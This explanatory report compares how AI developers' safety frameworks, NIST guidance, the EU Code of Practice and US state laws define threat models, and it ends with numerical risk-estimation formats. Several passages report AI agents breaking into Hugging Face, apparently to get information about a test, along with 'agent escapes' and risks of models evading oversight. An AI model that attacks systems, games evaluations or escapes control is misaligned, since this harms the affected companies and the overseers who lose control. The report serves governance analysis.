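In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it "will evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as deployment, and to reflect the environments in which future models operate. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but doesn't replace the framework.

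Since the August changes, OpenAI has treated a model in training as a possible threat actor. The 2025 framework was mainly about what people might do with a model after release, although it also required some safeguards against misaligned models inside the company. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

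The 2025 thresholds have remained in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but did not set out that standard. In August, some Astra training that met new, stricter requirements continued while many other tasks stayed paused.

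*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slow one of its own models because of cyber risks. The threshold therefore had an effect about sixteen months after OpenAI wrote it. But the framework lets OpenAI resume once it has specified safeguards, and OpenAI writes the standard itself. Outsiders could not have known beforehand what the company would consider sufficient.

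### Meta's scenarios and the "uniquely enable" test

The Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues rated starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each one, it gives a threat scenario and examples of the abilities a model would need. In the outcome called Cyber 1, a model compromises a large company's network from start to finish, even though the target keeps its software up to date and requires more than a password to log in. The scenario includes breaking in, moving through the network, gaining higher privileges, finding sensitive data and stealing it. The attack must also cost much less than the same service on the black market, or take little time.

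This is far more useful to a tester than "severe harm". It names the target and its defences, lists steps an observer could check, and gives a black-market price as a baseline. It doesn't describe the actor, identify the hardest step or estimate the loss. The example of an enabling ability is solving difficult hacking puzzles at a professional level, which is weaker evidence than success against a defended network.

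Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios and the company could not reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk. Suppose Meta and four other companies release models in the same month, and each model can carry out Cyber 1 alone. A strict reading of the test would not require Meta to stop, because an attacker could use any of the other four. The argument for the test is that withholding one model would prevent little harm if the other four were available. But all five companies could reason the same way and together make possible an attack that nobody could have carried out a month earlier.

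OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids part of this problem because its example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021. A model released in 2026 could meet the criterion even if a competitor had already released an equally capable one. However, OpenAI does consider competitors when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues found clauses that allow this in both OpenAI's framework and the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Even with a fixed baseline, standards can slip if a company may weaken its required safeguards whenever another company has weaker ones.

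Meta published version 2.0 in April 2026 under a new name. Zhang's quotations show that it sorts people who might build weapons by skill and resources, from small cells with low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources. For cyberattacks, it instead compares a model with work that would take expert teams a month or more. This comparison suits a model that works by itself, since the skill of the person who starts it may hardly matter.

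### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no measures to reduce it. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Since September 2025, it has also required this review before large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

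The level for harmful manipulation, added at the same time, is an example of this design. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm. The definition covers the ability and the effect, but not who would use the model, whom they would manipulate or how the manipulation would lead to harm. A developer could test whether a model changes people's minds and still not know whether the model had reached the level.

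The clearest published threat modelling in version 3.0 concerned theft. Zhang quotes Google's argument that the people who would gain most from AI help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal the model. Google compares them with the third of RAND's five levels of attacker, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The argument is useful because it links the choice of security to an actor, but it doesn't account for the thief and the user being different people, as a customer and an operator can be in the Diamond Model. For example, a criminal syndicate could steal the weights and publish or sell them.

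In April 2026, Flynn and colleagues announced "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. In July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework as the latest. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that the new tiers are set below the company's limits for CBRN weapons and misalignment, and that three types of dangerous capability now require stronger security. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes both changes as improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

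Some of the detail missing from the framework may now appear in other documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a single model, has a separate section on threat modelling for CBRN weapons before the results for the critical and tracked levels.

### Anthropic's thresholds and risk reports

Anthropic has gone further in moving its threat models out of the framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The thresholds also differ in the actors they cover, according to Zhang's quotations from version 3.1. For known weapons, Anthropic is concerned about individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it gives the example of a moderately resourced team with expert backing and also mentions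 actors with more resources and staff.

This pairing is sensible, because a beginner who can copy a known weapon with AI help probably still can't design a new one. It also means a model could be dangerous in experts' hands without crossing CB-1, or help beginners without approaching CB-2, which a single scale of "biological capability" would hide.

Since version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has used published Risk Reports to make much of its argument about how dangerous its models are. The August report's section on misaligned models sets out pathways and claims that critics can dispute one by one. A policy that has to apply to future models could hardly be as specific. The disadvantage is that the company writes each report about models it has already built, so outsiders don't know in advance which argument it will accept as good enough.

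The move may have happened partly because tests no longer give clear answers. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" under its existing approach. If a company can't show that a model falls below a threshold, it has to argue about the remaining risk in some other way.

The same revision, made in February, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, according to Axios. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is a serious argument, but it applies to nearly every safeguard that slows a company down. It also makes the threat model matter less to the decision, because a developer could accept that a pathway to harm is real and keep training.

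Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate document for legal compliance. Its *Frontier Compliance Framework* repeats some of the policy's descriptions of actors, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, but, according to Zhang's references, not all of them.

### How an outside rating scored the threat models

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. They grouped the criteria into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and weighted the groups equally. One researcher initially scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. They rated only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for a detailed model report. The Frontier Model Forum and the UK AI Safety Institute had also reviewed the frameworks but didn't score them.

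Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the criteria adapt practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop.

Meta scored highest on risk modelling (41%), followed by xAI (31%). The other ten developers scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. The raters considered xAI's five steps for a biological or chemical weapon the best practice in the industry, even though xAI's overall score was 16%.

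Several of the criteria test what a company does with its threat models after writing them:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do findings from red-teaming change the threat models? | No company scored above 10% |
| Does the company publish a probability or severity for each threat model? | None did |
| Does it put the most severe and probable risks first? | Scores from 0 to 75%, with Cohere highest |
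| Does anyone outside the company check the threat models? | Anthropic stood out, but only for the security of its models |
| Does it have a process for finding new kinds of risk? | No company scored above 10% |

Red-teaming means having people attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. If the findings don't feed back into the threat models, a company may keep testing only for the harms it first thought of. The scores also need careful interpretation. Cohere, for example, described a clear process for ranking risks and labelled harms from "low" to "very high", but it had no threat models to rank.

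The rating measures how much a company promises in writing, which may not match what it does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised in its framework. xAI's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

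Small differences in the scores may not be meaningful. Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20% are nearly equal, and another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covered more than the frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which shares an author with the rating, so the rating isn't independent evidence that these are the right things to measure. The scores for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI predate the latest versions of their frameworks.

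### Actors with a label but no definition

Zhang searched the same twelve developers' policies for every passage that describes a threat actor in CBRN or cyber misuse, and quoted each one with its page number. Eight policies describe an actor for CBRN weapons, and seven describe one for cyberattacks. The policies of Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI describe no actor for either.

The phrases Zhang takes from OpenAI's table of thresholds match the original word for word. For Google, the survey used version 3.0, although Google had published version 3.1 four days before Zhang's cut-off. The count is also generous, since it includes one G42 entry, "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage", that describes methods and could apply to anyone.

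Zhang's main criticism is that many policies name types of actors without defining them. A policy may refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without saying how much skill or money it means. Zhang asks what qualifies someone as an expert and what separates medium skill from low skill. The labels also differ between companies. Someone with an undergraduate science degree has a "basic" technical background under Anthropic's policy, could be "medium-skilled" under Microsoft's, and is probably a "novice" under OpenAI's if the degree is relevant. If all three companies said their models gave little help to the least skilled actors, they could mean different groups of people.

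Some descriptions are more precise and give testers a budget and a deadline. Magic, a small AI developer, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. RAND's second level of attacker is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

The lack of detail about actors matters most when a company promises realistic testing. Zhang notes that OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the high end of what people misusing a model could achieve, and that Microsoft wants its tests to match the resources those people have. Nobody can check either promise without knowing what those resources are. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published the least about actors.

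A threshold doesn't always need to specify an actor. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that can plan and carry out an attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. Almost anyone could provide the goal, so the attacker's skill matters little, although their access and intent still matter. Leaving out the actor is a much more serious flaw in thresholds that depend on how much a model helps someone, as most of those for biological weapons do.

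Precise definitions can also be too narrow. A company that worries only about an undergraduate with $1 million might overlook a retired chemist with $50,000, or argue that the chemist falls outside its threshold. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing several profiles and describing them as examples.

### Why developers publish so little detail

Developers seldom explain why they leave out detail. OpenAI explains this most directly, writing that much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It says it will keep developing its nuclear and radiological threat models and consult national security officials. Companies that keep the steps in biological and chemical pathways private can cite NIST's advice on publishing.

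The risk of helping an attacker is a poor reason to describe the actor vaguely, because stating a person's education, budget and deadline doesn't help anyone make a weapon. A company could publish profiles of its actors, its baseline and the size of harm it considers severe, and share the steps and bottlenecks only with government experts and outside evaluators. Companies differ in what they are willing to publish. For example, xAI disclosed a list of steps that others kept private.

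Another reason is that the models, and the understanding of what they can do, keep changing. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google gave the same reason for not deciding how much misalignment risk it would accept. Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves because, it said, research on them often lacks clear threat models. Developers can respond to uncertainty by revising their threat models often, so it is a weak reason not to write them. If every company waited for others to develop the threat models, no one would produce the research that Cohere wants.

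Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification as companies revised them over time. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. A dated list of changes with reasons would help. OpenAI's framework includes a change log and explains, for example, why the company separated AI self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy.

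Legal exposure is the hardest reason to confirm, because companies have little incentive to admit to it. Stelling and colleagues suggest it, noting that detailed commitments may create liability. California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but it doesn't require specific commitments, so companies have a reason to keep them vague. The raters reply that frameworks are meant to hold companies accountable. Their scores penalised phrases such as "may consider", which let a company act as it likes without breaking its word.

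## What do governments and standards bodies ask a threat model to contain?

NIST in the US gives the most detailed guidance on what a threat model should contain, but it has no power to enforce it. The EU's Code of Practice is less detailed, but since August 2026 a regulator has been able to fine companies that break the law behind it. California is less specific than either. It can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but it lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains.

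### NIST's threat profiles

NIST's January 2025 draft guidance has seven objectives. Three practices under the first cover most of threat modelling, which NIST wants developers to begin before they train a model.

In Practice 1.1, NIST asks developers to forecast what a new model will be able to do by looking at models already in use with similar abilities, which it calls "proxy models". Developers gather evidence on how often people misuse these models, how useful the models are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work. This approach suits a model that is slightly better than its predecessors. A company building the most capable model in the world may have no close match, so NIST also asks developers to assess how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast does not rule out that the model will need stronger safeguards, NIST suggests testing it more often during development.

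In Practice 1.2, developers write the threat profiles. Each one should identify:

1. the actor or actors who may misuse the model;
2. the chain of tasks required to cause the harm;
3. the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task;
4. the harm that the model could help the actor cause.

NIST recommends using real data, case studies or expert opinion. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a state would use an automated search for software flaws differently. Developers should also record why they think their list of profiles covers enough. Anthropic attempts this in Claim 7 of its Risk Report, but critics found the support weak.

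In Practice 1.3, developers estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm in each profile. They should take into account:

- the tools that actors already have, so that the estimate covers marginal risk;
- whether the model makes malicious activity larger, more frequent, cheaper or more effective;
- the actors' motivation, willingness and capacity, and how many of them there may be;
- existing barriers, such as limited access to physical materials, and how well society could defend itself.

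The baseline, the actor's intent and the existing defences are therefore part of the risk assessment, and a threat profile can be complete without them. This separation lets a developer revise a likelihood without rewriting the pathway, but someone who reads only the profiles won't learn how much the model adds to what criminals can already do.

NIST also suggests that developers compare their past risk assessments with what happened after similar models were released. This would show whether a company's threat models predict anything. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks contain no risk estimates, so outsiders can't easily make the comparison.

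### Two definitions of the same term

NIST's glossary defines a threat profile differently from Practice 1.2. It lists the actor, the malicious task or tasks they might accomplish using the model, how they could use the model for the task, and how this could cause harm. This definition includes only tasks the actor would do with the model, while Practice 1.2 covers every task leading to the harm, including those where the model doesn't help.

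Suppose a developer writes a profile of criminals who want to lock a hospital's files. To match the glossary, the profile could name the criminals, give their task as writing malicious software, describe them asking the model for code, and explain that the software locks the files. To follow Practice 1.2, it would also have to list getting into the network, spreading through it and collecting the ransom, and record how much the model helps with each step. If most groups fail to spread through the network, better code may change little, and only the longer profile would show this.

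In explaining why misuse risk is hard to manage, NIST notes that harm often requires a chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. This supports the longer version. The glossary entry does add one useful item, which is how the actor would use the model. A tester needs to know whether to imitate someone typing questions into a chatbot or someone running hundreds of agents. Developers can reasonably include both the full chain and the manner of use.

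The difference also affects what a company can claim. A developer could say that it has written threat profiles "as defined by NIST" even if the profiles don't describe the steps its model can't perform. An auditor should ask which definition the company used.

NIST's guidance covers only deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes accidental harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user behind them, so a developer could have followed all three of the guidance's practices without considering that kind of break-in.

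The guidance is also still a draft. NIST published the first version in July 2024 and revised it after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. The second version came out in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidance. In late 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no further steps after the consultation closed on 15 March 2025.

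### Risk scenarios in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

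The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and they assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The final version is dated 10 July 2025, according to an unofficial copy of the full text (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The Code includes the caveat that following it isn't conclusive evidence of obeying the law. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

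The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to identify an AI model's systemic risks. For each risk, they must write scenarios, model how it could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. They must do all this before they put the model on the market.

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. A company could therefore write "someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon" and argue that it had complied.

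Measure 3.3 adds a requirement for risk modelling, which the glossary describes as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. People often call this "threat modelling", but the glossary uses "risk modelling" because the other term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories must build on their scenarios and use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".

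Neither measure explicitly requires a threat actor, but other parts of the Code are hard to comply with without one. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as skilled as the scenario's misuse actors at getting dangerous performance out of a model. If the actor is described only as "someone", a tester can't know whether to spend an afternoon on prompts or three months on further training. Measure 6.1 also requires signatories to specify the threat actors their security should stop. They must therefore describe the people who might steal a model in more detail than the two measures require for the people who might misuse it.

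Vague scenarios can also reduce a company's obligations. A signatory may skip independent external evaluations if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the process. To qualify, the company must foresee no scenario materially different from those for the old model, which is easier to claim if the original scenarios were broad. The new model must also score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, which limits the problem.

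### The four specified risks and the lists of sources

Signatories must always assess four risks. The last column below is an interpretation, because the Code has no separate entry for the actor.

| Risk | What it covers | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by lowering barriers or raising the potential impact | Malicious people, or people who cause an accident |
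| Loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Malicious people |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not specified |

This is broader than the NIST draft, which leaves out AI systems that act on their own. The entries for weapons and cyberattacks cover both lowering the floor and raising the ceiling. The cyber entry adds "attack scaling", which includes a criminal who attacks more victims without becoming more skilled. "Lowering barriers" implies a baseline, but a company can still choose which tools and models to count in it.

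Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To help them, the Code lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other features of the setting. The capabilities include working autonomously and evading human oversight. The propensities include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for the law. The affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight.

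The lists covered the Hugging Face breach fairly well. A year before it happened, they included agents that cooperate with each other, evade oversight, ignore legal limits and have tools to act with. But they don't describe how these features combine into a pathway to harm. Choosing one item from each list gives 1,820 combinations, and OpenAI could not have learned from the lists that its agents might attack a company because it could hold information about a test.

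The number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors appear only in the third list, as part of its item on the balance between attack and defence. A company could therefore treat these actors as a minor feature of the setting.

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate". A company therefore has to estimate how likely an attempt is or state an assumption about it. For weapons, many developers describe only what would happen if somebody tried, which isn't enough to satisfy the measure.

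The Code requires companies to report more than most safety frameworks do. A company's report on a model must include the results of its risk modelling, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had wanted a statement of this kind. These reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and companies publish summaries only as necessary, so the public may be unable to read the most complete threat models written for Europe.

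CSET judges that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. That seems right for reporting and testing, but less clearly so for the content of scenarios. There, a company's duty depends on the words "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", and there is no agreed method to compare its work with.

### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million. The Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases,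 according to a Commission spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

These powers enforce the Act, and the Code is only one way of complying with it. To fine a company over a poor scenario, the Commission would probably have to argue that the company had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and cite the scenario as evidence.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*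 that companies whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions on Article 55, which requires them to assess that risk.

The first real test of that duty may be the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, which might not begin until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

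People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although the Act has exemptions for research. If the Commission takes this view, a developer could break the law by leaving a harm pathway out of its risk assessment, even when the harm came from a test rather than a released product. If it decides the research exemptions apply, the Act would barely apply to models that cause harm before release.

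### Harm thresholds in US state laws

State laws in the US define the harm much more precisely than the EU Code does, but they are no more precise about how a model would lead to it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count toward the first figure, though summaries often shorten it to "50 deaths".

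The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some of the cases that cyber threat models treat as most likely. If AI helps criminals carry out 300 attacks that cause $10 million in losses each, the total is $3 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. An attack that causes $2 billion in losses would also seem to fall outside the second condition if people approved the main decisions, as they did in the espionage campaign disclosed in 2025.

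SB 53 includes a partial baseline. It excludes harm from information a model gives out if that information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This resembles Kapoor and colleagues' point about facts on pandemic pathogens. The exclusion doesn't address other ways AI could help, such as doing the work of extra team members.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's, which has a lower threshold for deaths and injuries and so covers more scenarios. Because the two states share a definition, a developer doesn't need a separate threat model for each.

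Neither law requires a threat model. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage risk from models used inside the company. A developer could do all of this without identifying an actor or listing the steps that lead to harm. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a final NIST document could influence frameworks in California even if the document remained voluntary.

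OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already uses similar figures. A legal threshold for harm is easy to copy into a policy, so it may spread faster than good practice for describing actors or pathways.

### British and Chinese guidance

The UK has no law requiring AI developers to produce threat models. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, which recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve. They should describe the outcomes they want to prevent, the threat actors and attack scenarios they have in mind, and their assumptions before they collect evidence that the safeguards work.

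This puts the actor near the beginning, whereas the EU Code's rules on scenarios leave it out. The principles probably include the actor because a test of safeguards means little unless it specifies an attacker. They are less useful for estimating how much harm to expect, since a developer can test a safeguard without knowing how many people will try to get past it.

China's main official document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in how it is used. One risk is that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to develop and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework pairs risks with countermeasures but doesn't explain how developers should describe the pathway to a harm or estimate its probability.

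The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, is closer to a method for threat modelling. It is separate from the similarly titled framework behind SaferAI's ratings. It analyses each risk through the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, which correspond roughly to affordances, the threat actor and the model's abilities. Considering the three together discourages developers from treating a capability score as a risk. The framework is a recommendation from some Chinese researchers, not a government rule that Chinese companies must follow.

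### The vocabulary of ISO 31000

Many of these documents use terms from ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. It divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, followed by treatment. The EU Code uses nearly the same sequence but replaces "evaluation" with "acceptance determination" and "treatment" with "mitigation". A companion standard, IEC 31010, describes assessment techniques, including scenario analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

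The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This suits a company protecting its plans but fits public safety badly, because strangers' lives matter even when protecting them isn't one of the company's objectives. NIST instead defines risk as a combination of the probability and magnitude of harm, and the Code likewise refers to the AI Act's definition, which combines the probability and severity of harm.

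ISO's vocabulary may also explain why the Code has no entry for the actor. ISO 31000 uses "risk source" for anything that could give rise to a risk, alone or in combination, and the Code defines a systemic risk source in almost the same words. The term covers both a corroded pipe and a terrorist, and does not reflect that a terrorist can choose another target after seeing the defences, which was Brown and Cox's objection to engineering methods. Writers who adopt ISO's process for AI misuse therefore need to add the actor's intent and resources.

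### The documents compared

The table shows how the NIST draft, the EU Code and the two state laws treat the nine components of a threat model. In the Code's column, "requires" applies to companies that have signed the Code.

| Component | NIST draft | EU Code of Practice | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Recommends | Omits from scenarios, but requires for security | Omit |
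| Intent | Recommends, in the risk assessment | Lists motivation as part of a possible risk source | Omit |
| Resources | Recommends, as the actor's capacity | Requires testers to match misuse actors' skill with models | Omit |
| Target and defences | Recommends assessing existing defences | Lists as possible risk sources | Omit |
| Steps | Recommends in Practice 1.2, but not in the glossary | Requires, as pathways | Omit |
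| Bottlenecks | Recommends assessing existing barriers | Omits | Omit |
| Size of harm | Recommends an estimate of impact | Requires an estimate of severity | Set a minimum of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Access to the AI | Recommends, for testing and release decisions | Requires an assessment of affordances | Require developers to address internal use |
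| AI's marginal role | Recommends a comparison with existing tools | Implied for weapons and cyberattacks | Require a material contribution and exclude some public information |

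## Should a threat model be a written scenario or a numerical model?

The EU Code of Practice lets companies estimate a risk with a number or a label such as "moderate", so they can choose how formal their threat models are. A written scenario is quick to produce and easy to discuss, but it rarely shows how likely its events are. A numerical model can, if somebody can supply believable numbers. Most numerical models also contain a written scenario, because an analyst has to describe a step before estimating how often people fail at it.

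### Formats from a story to a simulation

| Format | What the analyst needs | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Knowledge of the subject | One sequence of events, which may be unlikely |
| Scenario card | An entry for each component | Assumptions and gaps that a reader can question one by one |
| Attack, event or fault tree | The steps and the alternative routes | The steps an attacker can't avoid, and those with a substitute |
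| Bayesian network | A probability for each step under every condition that affects it | A total that allows for links between steps |
| Simulation with expert estimates | A range for each quantity, usually from several experts | A range for the harm, and the inputs that make it wide |

A story follows one attacker from start to finish. It can include events that a list of components would miss, such as an intruder noticing a better target halfway through. It usually leaves out failed attacks, such as a fraud in which every invoice goes to a spam folder, because few people would write a story about one. A scenario card, like the one for the fake invoices, splits the story into entries, so a reader can dispute the baseline and still accept the description of the actor.

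A tree diagram adds alternative paths to a threat model. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Branches are joined by "and" if the attacker needs all of them and by "or" if any one is enough. An event tree runs forward from a first event, such as sending a fake invoice, and splits wherever a defence might stop the attempt. A fault tree runs backward from the harm to its possible causes. Even without numbers, a tree can show that a better email filter won't stop thieves who can also send their invoices by post.

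A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects, and every event has a probability for each combination of its causes. A Bayesian network helps when one fact influences several steps. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each quantity from the range that experts consider plausible, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a spread of harm estimates instead of a single figure.

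### The basic formula

Most numerical threat models rely on one multiplication:

expected harm = attempts × probability of step 1 × probability of step 2 × … × harm per success

Expected harm is the average over many years, so the harm in any one year may be much higher or lower. The formula is the earlier four-part calculation, except that it merges the number of actors and the attempts each makes into one figure and splits the chance of success into steps.

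Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three thieves send 1,000 fake invoices a year. Half of them (500) reach someone who can pay, and one in five of those people (100) believes the invoice and pays. In 40% of those cases (40), the thieves move the money before the bank recalls it. Each success costs a firm $50,000, so the yearly loss is $2 million.

| Change | Successes | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
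| None | 40 | $2 million |
| Belief and payment rise from 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 | $5 million |
| Arrival rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 72 | $3.6 million |
| Arrival becomes certain | 80 | $4 million |
| Belief and payment become certain | 200 | $10 million |
| Moving the money becomes certain | 100 | $5 million |

If AI improves one step that succeeds with probability p, it can multiply the harm by at most 1/p, because the probability cannot exceed 1. The limit is a factor of 2 for arrival, 5 for belief and payment, and 2.5 for moving the money. If AI made all three steps certain, the loss would rise 25-fold to $50 million, and only more invoices or larger ones could increase it further.

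The limit expresses the idea of a bottleneck in numbers, because the least likely step has the most room for improvement. It doesn't show whether AI can improve that step. The limit can also save work. In its cyber models, described below, SaferAI makes no new estimates for steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since even if attackers always succeeded at such a step, the harm would rise by at most 18%.

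The invoice figures are based on the assumption that the thieves send 1,000 invoices whatever happens. In practice they might send 5,000 if a language model writes them in seconds, and early success might attract imitators. Firms might also become more careful after the first losses.

The other assumption is that each probability describes the invoices that got through the earlier steps. The steps don't have to be independent, but if AI changes which invoices get through, later probabilities can change too. Suppose the 400 extra invoices that arrive when the first step rises to 0.9 go to firms with stricter filters, where only one person in ten believes a fake. Then 100 of the original 500 recipients and 40 of the extra 400 pay, which makes 140 payments and 56 successes. The loss is $2.8 million instead of $3.6 million.

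### Linked steps and uncertain numbers

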